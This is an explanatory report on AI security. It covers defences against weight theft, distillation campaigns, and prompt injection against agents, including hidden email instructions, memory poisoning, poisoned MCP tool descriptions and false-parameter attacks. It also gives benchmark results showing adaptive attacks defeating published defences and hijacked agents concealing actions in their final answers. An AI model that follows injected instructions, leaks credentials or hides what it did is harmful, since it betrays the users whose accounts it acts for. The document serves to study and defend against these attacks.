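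In their main test, Jain and colleagues copied an accelerator's memory and tried to rebuild the model from it. To favor the attacker, they assumed it already knew the model's architecture and had one correct example of its output. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. Shuffling took 1.5 to 3 seconds and the dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, but they measured no slowdown in normal use.

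Eight hours is a short time for a state, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who can work on a memory copy for months. The evidence on wiretapping is weaker still. Jain and colleagues simulated the wiretap in software, and the model they recovered was a small image-style classifier, not a language model. Shuffling cut the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is chance level for two possible answers. The dummy traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would not hinder a thief much.

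Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible. Their method fails if an attacker controls the host computer, because the attacker can then read the map. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker does control the host, but that nobody is reading the memory from outside. A provider worried about both attacks would need both defences, plus protection for the verification server.

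### Copying a model by asking it questions

A customer can sometimes recover a small part of a model's weights without breaking in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention researchers who used ordinary paid access to extract the embedding matrix of OpenAI models. This table turns tokens into numbers and is far from a working copy of a model.

Distillation copies what a model does without recovering its weights. The copier sends the model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same prompts similarly. If the prompts cover enough programming problems, for example, the new model learns to solve problems that were not among them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies also recognise distillation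 as a legitimate technique. The dispute is over companies that use it to copy a competitor's model without permission.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published a joint warning about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", according to the NSA's notice. They accused six companies based in China of running them: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

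Limits on outgoing data are little use against this kind of copying. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, or roughly 4.5 gigabytes of plain text, which is less than 0.5% of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. Billions of tokens over millions of interactions also suggests roughly a thousand tokens per interaction, the length of a fairly ordinary answer. The copier doesn't need to hide anything in the text because it wants the text itself, which the provider is selling.

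Distillation has limits. A copier who collects 7 billion tokens of answers has about a thousandth of the 7 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen2, so the copier still needs a capable model to start from and the computers to train it. Brown and colleagues add that models distilled through queries alone usually perform significantly worse than the original. Even so, the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). An imperfect copy can still save a company a great deal of research, but the agencies' claim needs evidence about how the companies trained their models, which token counts cannot provide.

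### Can a provider recognise a copier?

Providers can check customers' identities, which makes it harder to open thousands of accounts under false names. These checks work less well when a customer buys access through a reseller, because the provider may see only the reseller. Providers can also monitor queries for patterns across accounts, such as many supposedly unrelated customers working through the same list of problems. A single prompt from such a list reveals little, since a student might ask the same question.

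According to OffSeq's summary of the September warning, the agencies want cloud companies and resellers to help. They recommend monitoring behaviour, sharing information about campaigns, and changing the answers to suspicious requests to make copying more expensive. A provider that degrades answers this way needs to be fairly sure of its suspicion, or it will give honest customers a worse product.

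OffSeq also lists differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to a system's outputs to limit what anyone can learn about any one record in its training data. This is an odd defense against copying, because a copier wants the model's general skill rather than any single record. Noise strong enough to hide that skill would probably make the answers much less useful to everyone else too.

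Governments can add penalties, but only after proving who was behind the accounts. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the American government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much. None of the measures removes the underlying problem that a provider has to give good answers to strangers to stay in business.

Agents may make the problem worse. A chat answer shows the result of a task, while a record of an agent's work also shows the steps it took, such as which file it opened, what it did when a test failed, and when it stopped. Someone training a competing agent needs examples of these decisions. They can also run the finished code to see whether it works and discard every record in which the agent failed. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists agentic abilities, reasoning and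 coding among the abilities competitors could gain through distillation.

This is a good reason to expect agent records to be valuable, but it doesn't prove that they are worth more per token than chat answers. Agent records are long and may contain a lot of routine output. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same number of tokens, one on chat answers and one on agent records, and compare them on new tasks. For now, a provider has reason to protect agent records at least as carefully as answers. It can withhold some of the model's intermediate reasoning, but if the agent works on the customer's computer, the provider has to send the commands there.

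### Know-how that fits in a conversation

The techniques used to build a model could help a thief improve their next several models, whereas stolen weights give them only one finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these techniques algorithmic insights. They include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

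Selling access to a model can reveal some of the techniques used to build it. Any customer who sees the model reason at length before answering learns that this approach works, and may get further clues from how long the answers take. Other techniques, such as a small change to the training procedure, may leave no visible trace. Anyone who learns a technique this way still needs data, engineers and computing power to build a model with it.

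In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND extended the earlier scale for weights to this kind of knowledge. With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 methods of attack. Six are new to the framework, including getting information from former employees and drawing it out of current ones in friendly conversation. The experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, because these methods rely on the company's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Like the scale for weights, this one rests on expert judgement.

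A limit on outgoing data that is designed to stop terabytes won't stop a few lines of code. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. At the second of five security levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal labels and monitoring of information that moves between groups. The fourth separates groups with encryption and forbids AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive groups, and researchers' travel is restricted. Good research often comes from combining ideas across groups, so these rules could slow the work they protect. The experts disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

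The rule on coding assistants is likely to matter more as laboratories use agents for their own research. An assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to see it. Outsiders can exploit the same access, even if the weights stay secure. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that let attackers use prompt injection to extract source code and access keys from private projects.

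### Is secrecy worth a few months?

A sceptic can object that a leading company could spend years building shielded rooms to protect abilities that anyone will soon be able to download in an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by only a few months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in July that the gap on cyber tasks was also a matter of months.

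The objection does limit how much protection a model needs. If the model is four months ahead of open-weight models, a thief who needs 200 days to extract the weights ends up with something no better than a free download, while one who needs 12.5 days has the model for more than three months before open-weight models catch up. Slowing a leak is therefore valuable even if the provider can't stop it. A short lead also makes cheap measures such as upload limits more attractive, because they only have to work for a short time.

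Even a lead of a few months may matter. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, its developer can use that time to help software makers fix them before attackers have the same tool. The lead can also be longer than average for a particular dangerous ability. Comparisons of released models leave out the ones a company keeps for internal use, which may be further ahead.

How far open-weight models lag may depend on security. Several of the companies accused of distillation publish the weights of their own models. If much of their progress comes from training on American models' answers, better defences against copying would make open-weight models fall further behind. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, so the present gap is weak evidence that protecting a model's abilities is pointless.

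These replies do not justify spending the same amount to protect every model. If a free model will match a company's product by next spring, the company has little reason to accept the delays that SL5 security would cause. The case for SL5 is much stronger for an unreleased model that can break into systems nobody has had time to repair.

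## How does prompt injection hijack an agent?

An outsider may be able to hijack an agent just by sending it an email, whereas stealing a model's weights requires breaking into the systems that hold them. The attacker can type malicious text into the model's prompt, which is called direct prompt injection, or leave it somewhere the model will read it later, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, which is called indirect prompt injection. Agents are especially exposed to indirect injection because so much of their work is reading what other people wrote.

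### One stream of text

A well-built database program receives commands and customer data through separate inputs, so if a customer types a command into the "name" box, the program simply stores it as a name. A language model has only one input. The harness joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

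Harnesses put markers between the parts of the model's input, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, explains that untrusted text can still imitate trusted text because the model processes the markers and the text between them as a single sequence. Markers and training make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but they can't rule it out the way a file permission rules out access to a file.

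Developers also can't just train models to ignore every instruction outside the user's message, because users often want those instructions followed. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to set up a project by following its README file. The agent has to follow a stranger's instructions, but only the ones that serve the programmer's purpose. An attacker can disguise a harmful step as one of those instructions.

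### From a hostile email to a wrong action

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an email agent to list this week's invoices. One of the messages looks like a delivery notice, but an attacker has used white text on a white background to ask AI assistants to forward recent invoices to an outside address.

The mail tool returns this message along with the others, and the harness adds it to the model's input. If the system has a filter for suspicious text, the passage has to get past it. The model may then just produce the list. But if the passage has changed the model's output probabilities enough, the model next outputs a valid request for the mail tool to send the invoices to the attacker's address. The harness runs the request, and the mail server accepts the agent's valid token and sends the invoices. The agent then finishes the list, and the bookkeeper sees what she asked for.

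The attack can fail at any of these steps. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) breaks down 461,640 entries to a contest in which people tried to hijack a defended email assistant. The defences detected about half of the entries after the assistant had retrieved them. Another 47% got past the defences but did not trigger a tool call. In about 1% of cases, the assistant called the tool but got the recipient or the content wrong. The attack fully succeeded in 0.72% of entries.

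That is still about 3,300 working attacks. The percentage is also a poor measure of how often a skilled attacker would succeed, because contest entrants can submit half-formed ideas to see what happens.

### The same email in a hosted service

If the bookkeeper pastes the same emails into a chat page, the hidden passage may influence the model just as strongly, but it can only make the answer wrong. The list might say that a supplier has a new bank account, and she might phone the supplier before paying. An agent can send the invoices out without anyone reading anything first.

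Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, makes the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. He considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments.

### Memory poisoning

An injection can also plant a false note in an agent's memory, which is called memory poisoning. The delivery notice might make the agent record that the bookkeeper wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. In later sessions, the harness loads this note alongside her real preferences, and a filter that scans only incoming mail won't check it.

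The attacker has to succeed only once, and the damage may come weeks later during an unrelated task. The attack is also hard to investigate, because the log of the session in which the agent leaked the invoices contains no hostile email. The harness could record where each note came from, but that becomes difficult when a model condenses forty emails into one note.

There is little evidence on how well memory poisoning works. Of the 37 attack papers in their survey, Wang and colleagues list only one that targets an agent's memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four attacks, including memory poisoning, that research teams demonstrated within about ten days in July 2026. A test that ends when the agent gives its answer would miss a malicious note in memory that has no effect until the following week.

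### How researchers measure the attack

AgentDojo, the most common test environment in these studies, simulates four settings: a workspace with email and a calendar, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases. Later versions have more than 900.

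In each case, the attacker's text sits somewhere an outsider could realistically have put it, such as the body of an email. The agent works on the user's task, and a short program then checks whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The main result is the attack success rate:

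**attack success rate = cases in which the attacker's goal is reached ÷ all cases**

A low attack success rate can also mean the agent is incompetent. In the first tests, run in 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo therefore also runs the attacker's tasks as ordinary requests to check whether the model can do them. Debenedetti and colleagues also report how many user tasks the agent completes, since an agent could resist every attack by refusing every task, which would make it useless.

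### Attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is to run it against a fixed list of known injections, but real attackers can change their text when an injection fails. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this in 2024 and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Many continued to use the attacks it came with.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. For each defence, the team chose an automated method that wrote an attack, scored how close it came to working, and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a contest in which more than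 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences that use prompts to keep the model focused on the user's task let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters that scan for injections failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

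Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time with it.

These results are for very determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacks plenty of computing power, and against the filters they let the attacker see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. But the human contestants had only limited information, and in every case in a selected set, at least one of the hundreds of contestants succeeded. The automated search succeeded in 69% of those cases. A company whose agent reads the open web is in roughly the same position, since many people can attack it and only one has to succeed.

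Filters have a similar problem even when nobody attacks them directly. Hashmi and colleagues used emails from the contest's two phases to train a detector to recognise those that would trigger a tool call. When they mixed the phases and tested it on emails it hadn't seen, it scored 0.527 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, it scored 0.077. A company that tests its filter on last year's attacks could similarly overestimate how well it will catch new ones.

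### Injections that contain no instruction

Suppose the hostile email gives a false account number for a supplier but contains no instructions to the agent. The bookkeeper has asked the agent to pay the supplier using the details in the email, so the agent pays the false account. Separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the attacker supplied only data.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI for tasks like this, in which the agent has to use what it reads to decide what to do next. They argue that older benchmarks flatter defences that simply keep outside text from affecting the agent's plan. By their count, 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed cannot support such tasks. AgentPI covers five types:

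| What the agent has to do | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Call a tool the user has named | The agent calls a different tool |
| Copy a detail, such as an account number, into a tool request | The detail |
| Choose between two actions depending on what it reads | The facts that decide the choice |
| Calculate something, such as the lowest price | The result of the calculation |
| Follow the instructions in a file the user has named | The file now includes a harmful instruction |

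They tested eight defences. Two of the stronger ones, Progent and MELON, cut the success rate of the first and last types of attack almost to zero, but did little better than no defence on the middle three. A program can check whether the agent is allowed to make payments, but not whether it has the right account number. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it.

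Wang and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini, which was small and already old by 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer models. The difficulty with false facts will probably last longer. A better model might notice that an account number differs from last month's, but if the supplier is new, the model has no earlier number to compare.

### Attacks the user never sees

People who use agents might hope to notice when something has gone wrong. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested this by dividing successful injections into those that the agent's final answer mentioned and those it did not. They ran 949 AgentDojo cases on four models and used another language model to read the answers, checking a sample of its judgements against human ones. The results for an attack they designed to stay hidden, with no defences in place, were:

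| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded and stayed hidden | Share of successes that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

An older attack succeeded almost as often on the Llama model, at 32.1%, but stayed hidden in only 2.6% of all cases. The ordinary success rate makes the two attacks look equally dangerous, even though users would usually notice only the older one.

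Whether an agent's answer reveals the attack depends largely on what the agent did last. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of older attacks and found that agents' answers tend to describe their most recent work. In 68% of the hidden cases, the agent had returned to the user's task after completing the attacker's. In 71% of the visible cases, the agent had stopped after the attacker's task and so reported that task in its answer.

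None of these four models is a current frontier model, and an agent that displays each step might give the user more warning. Still, an agent's final answer is a poor way to check whether it was hijacked. Someone who read a log of every tool call would see the forwarded invoices.

### What a low success rate means

Recent models resist injection much better than these. Anthropic reported that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

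The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce zero successes one time in 20. But they are not a random sample, because they can't include attacks that people haven't invented yet.

OpenAI's results are harder to compare. The company reported that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct injection and higher ones against attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that description doesn't include how often attacks succeed. Meta publishes AgentDojo results for its defences, and two of them together cut the attack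 success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat. One is a version of PromptGuard, a filter that Nasr and colleagues beat more than 90% of the time with adaptive attacks.

How often prompt injection succeeds also depends on what the model is doing. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

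An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that one result says nothing about the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

At a 1% success rate, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 99% in 500. Anthropic says that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

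Real attempts are not fully independent, and Gray Swan's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show how much this matters. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

| Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula greatly overestimates attackers' success at 100 attempts. One likely reason is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and succeed 7.5% of the time on each attempt in the rest. The expected results would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Three figures can't prove this explanation, but they suggest that repeating an attack eventually stops helping in some cases.

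The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts, while the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' experiments learned a great deal from theirs.

For Opus 5, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts implies about 0.13% per attempt under the same assumption. That may be low enough to protect one person's mailbox from an attacker who sends a few emails. But if 100,000 agents open a malicious page and each has a 0.13% chance of being hijacked, the attacker can expect about 130 successes. This average holds even if the attempts are not independent. An attacker may therefore profit from a success rate that is acceptable to a single user.

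### What criminals have done so far

Public evidence from 2026 shows people trying indirect injection on real websites, but few signs that it has worked. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises separate studies that Google and Forcepoint published in April. Google searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month and found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, and instructions to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which shows growing interest but not how common such injections are.

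One of Forcepoint's ten examples contained complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

In July, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, one used a fake download site for a Python software library. The site contained hidden text instructing agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee to a few dollars to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, and four made the payment. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but never the amount of the fee, so there is no evidence that the site tricked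 a real user's agent into paying.

In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that agents had been tricked into running malware by a rogue AGENTS.md, a type of file that gives agents instructions. Agents will read anything in such a file.

Researchers have had clearer successes in demonstrations. In June, the security company LayerX got six AI browsers and browser plugins, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension, to copy login credentials from a harmless test file and send them to an attacker. A malicious web page presented the theft as part of a game, and none of the six objected, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem and that Anthropic's attempted fix failed.

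The gap between demonstrations and known crimes may be partly due to poor detection. A victim whose agent gave a normal-looking answer may not know that anything happened, and a company that finds an unexplained payment may blame a stolen password. Most criminals may also still find ordinary phishing easier. If so, injection will become more attractive as more people let agents spend their money.

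## How do stolen credentials and poisoned tools turn a hijack into a breach?

A hijacked agent can usually do only what its credentials and tools allow. An injected instruction to forward invoices fails if the harness has no mail tool or the mail server rejects the agent's token, so some attackers now skip the injection and steal credentials or poison tools instead.

### Acting in the user's name

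When the bookkeeper connected her mailbox, she gave the agent delegated authority, meaning permission to act in her name without asking her each time. The harness attaches her token to every request it sends to the mail server. The server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, and covers the action. A request prompted by a hidden instruction passes all three checks, and the server's log shows the bookkeeper's account forwarding mail.

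An agent that controls a web browser may not need a separate token, because the user is already logged in to many sites. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a demonstration against an AI browser called Fellou. The user only told it to open a web page. Text on that page made the browser go to the user's Gmail account, which the attacker couldn't access directly, and send private data from it to another site.

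This kind of failure is much older than language models. The programmer Norm Hardy described it in 1988 as the confused deputy problem, using a case from a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. One customer chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

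The compiler used permissions from the company to act on a file name from a customer. An agent can make the same mistake more easily. The compiler's customers could give it only a file name, but anyone who can email an agent can ask it, in whole sentences, to do anything it is able to do.

### A broad key and a narrow key

The damage from a stolen credential depends on its scope (what it lets its holder do), its lifetime (how long it works) and its reach (which systems accept it, and from where). Suppose the bookkeeper's company runs two copies of an agent. One has a permanent key to her whole office account. The other gets a new key each morning that lets it read the invoices folder, expires after one hour and works only from the company's server.

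| What happens | Broad, permanent key | Narrow, one-hour key |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction hijacks the agent while it is working | The attacker can search years of mail, open shared files and send messages in her name | The attacker can make the agent read invoices, but needs some other tool to get them out |
| A thief copies the key and immediately tries it from another machine | It works | The server rejects it because of where the request came from |
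| A thief finds the key in an old log three weeks later | It works | It has expired |

Giving credentials a short lifetime is not enough by itself. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes six machines that stole 53 bait credentials from decoy servers over six days. Whoever ran them tried to use each credential on Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds of stealing it. A one-hour expiry would not stop a thief that fast. Expiry helps more when somebody finds an old key in a log or a backup.

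Expiry also does little against an attacker who controls the agent instead of the key. The harness will fetch a new key when the old one expires, and any false note the attacker has planted in the agent's memory will remain. Narrowing the key's scope limits the damage whether the attacker has stolen the key or hijacked the agent.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, investigated an incident in which attackers obtained a token for an entire account, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The token was associated with a compromised system for building and testing software. It worked from any address and had no cap on the number of requests. Investigators counted about 400 requests to export databases within one hour, but Cloudflare did not confirm whether any succeeded.

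A simple upper limit shows what each restriction would have done:

**requests a thief can make = requests per hour × hours until the key stops working**

At 400 requests an hour, an attacker could make about 200,000 requests with a stolen token that lasts three more weeks, but only 400 with one that lasts an hour. Capping the one-hour token at ten requests an hour would reduce that to ten. But if a single request can return a whole database, even ten are too many, and only narrowing the token's scope helps.

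Companies that use several AI models often send their requests through a gateway, which stores a key for each provider in one place. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, notes that one installation of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, can hold keys for every provider it connects to. Between 3 October and mid-November 2026, Amazon used decoy servers to observe a campaign in which AI agents searched for exposed applications and tested the keys they found. Columbus Post reports that the attackers prioritized gateways, although Amazon could not verify every theft the agents recorded.

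### How an agent learns what a tool does

A model has to read about a tool before it can use it. Many agents get this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 so that one agent could work with tools from many makers. The agent acts as the client, and the tools sit behind programs called MCP servers. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The harness connects to a server and requests a list of its tools.
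2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs the tool needs.
3. The harness puts the descriptions of all the available tools into the model's input, along with the user's request. It includes them again at every turn of the loop.
4. If the model requests a tool, the server runs the tool's code and returns the result to the harness.

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides malicious instructions or code in a tool, its description or its output. A poisoned description can work even if the agent never uses the tool, because the model reads all the descriptions when choosing a tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to move $5,000 between two accounts. The agent has tools for checking identity, making transfers, sending email and backing up account details. The attacker has changed only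 the backup tool's description, adding a false claim that the account details must be sent to an outside address before a transfer. The agent never calls the backup tool, but it uses the ordinary email tool to send the details to the attacker and then makes the transfer.

An engineer who inspected the backup tool's code would find nothing wrong, and the log would show no calls to that tool. The harmful step would appear in the log under the email tool, which nobody had tampered with.

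If the attacker also controls the tool's code, that code can copy files and keys from the machine it runs on, as any malware can. The tool's description and results also go into the model's input, where they can steer the agent towards other tools. Sandboxing the code and filtering the text each address only one of these threats.

An attacker can compromise a tool without having made it. Wiz found attackers exploiting MCP servers exposed to the internet to run their own code. Malicious code can also arrive with an update. *Canary Credentials*, from the security company AppSec Labs, reports that a single supply-chain attack compromised the well-known projects LiteLLM, Trivy and KICS, and that the malicious code ran unnoticed across hundreds of organisations. Compromising a gateway like LiteLLM could give an attacker the keys to several AI services.

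### How well poisoned descriptions work

Shi and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, which has 76 different tools across four settings. They poisoned the descriptions of tools that agents rarely use to target sensitive tools that agents use often, such as the tool for sending money. The attacker's goals were to receive a payment, get copies of emails, leak messages to a Slack channel, and have the agent book a hotel for the attacker.

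None of the five existing defences the researchers tried solved the problem, and attack success remained relatively high against all of them. One defence told the model to ignore unrelated instructions, another removed tools that looked irrelevant to the task, and a third repeated the user's request after every step. The two most advanced, DRIFT and Progent, restrict what the agent may do, and the researchers tailored some of the poisoned descriptions to mislead these two. The agents also completed most of their users' tasks while under attack, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

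The test was hard on the defences in that the researchers poisoned nearly half of the tools in each setting, including 5 of the 11 in the bank. An agent with one bad tool among dozens would see the false claim once instead of several times, and might be less likely to act on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an attacker can succeed this way than of how often attackers would.

A second study found that simple poisoned descriptions can stop working during long tasks. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a legitimate search tool and a malicious tool posing as a translator. The translator's description included an instruction to call it whenever a certain piece of garbled text appeared. In each version of the 20-round task, the researchers introduced the garbled text at a different point, from the second round to the twentieth. They ran each version 20 times.

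The attack failed from the start on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes fell for it in early rounds, but the attack's success rate soon dropped to nearly zero. The attack failed on the small model because the model did not connect the garbled text with an instruction it had read much earlier, not because it recognised the trick. When the researchers began the small model's reasoning with a few words that mentioned the garbled text, it called the malicious tool about 90% of the time, even in the round with the lowest rate.

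Zhou and colleagues then developed an automated method for finding text that makes a model draw the connection without help. They report that it worked in seven kinds of long task and also worked on models it had not been designed for. Long tasks are therefore weak protection against a skilled attacker. Models that keep better track of long tasks may be more vulnerable to the simple version, though this experiment did not test that.

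These findings fit those of Shi and colleagues. The descriptions in the bank example included an instruction to add a step to the current task, which the model could take immediately, while the fake translator depended on the model remembering a rare condition many rounds later. An attacker who wants to steal from as many users as possible would probably choose the first approach, while one waiting for a particular document would need the second.

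### The right tool with the wrong details

In parameter poisoning, the agent makes the call the user wanted, but with a detail the attacker supplied, such as a different recipient or amount. The attacker may not have to tamper with the tools or trigger an unexpected action. AgentPI's tests of false facts, described earlier, used only a small, old model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer, larger models in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*.

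The experiment used 144 pairs of cases built on AgentDojo. Both cases in a pair had the same user task, but one included false information in something an outsider could write, such as an email, a review or a transaction note. An attack succeeded if the attacker's value ended up in a tool call the agent made. With no defence, this happened in 134 of the 144 cases with false information (93%) for Qwen3.6-27B and 83 (58%) for GPT-4o. Qwen3.6-27B is the newer model and was better at the ordinary tasks, so more capable models are not automatically harder to deceive in this way.

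In the paper's main example, the agent sent money to the account number in the attacker's text, even though the correct number was available in a payee record that the attacker could not change. This is a worse mistake than paying a new supplier whose details nobody has on file, because the agent could have checked the number against the record.

Defences that monitor for suspicious actions have little to detect here. MELON, for example, let through 79% of the attacks on Qwen3.6-27B. A narrow credential may not help either, unless it also limits whom the agent can pay.

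### Two million prompts with bait in them

All three of these studies used simulated tools and money. The largest recent field experiment examined what happens to real requests after they leave the customer. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the results on 19 November. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team wanted to know who reads the prompts that people send to AI services.

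From July to November, the team sent nearly two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that nobody has an honest reason to use. The tokens included web addresses and keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Each token went to one provider in one request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If somebody later used a key, the team could tell which prompt it came from and which provider had received it.

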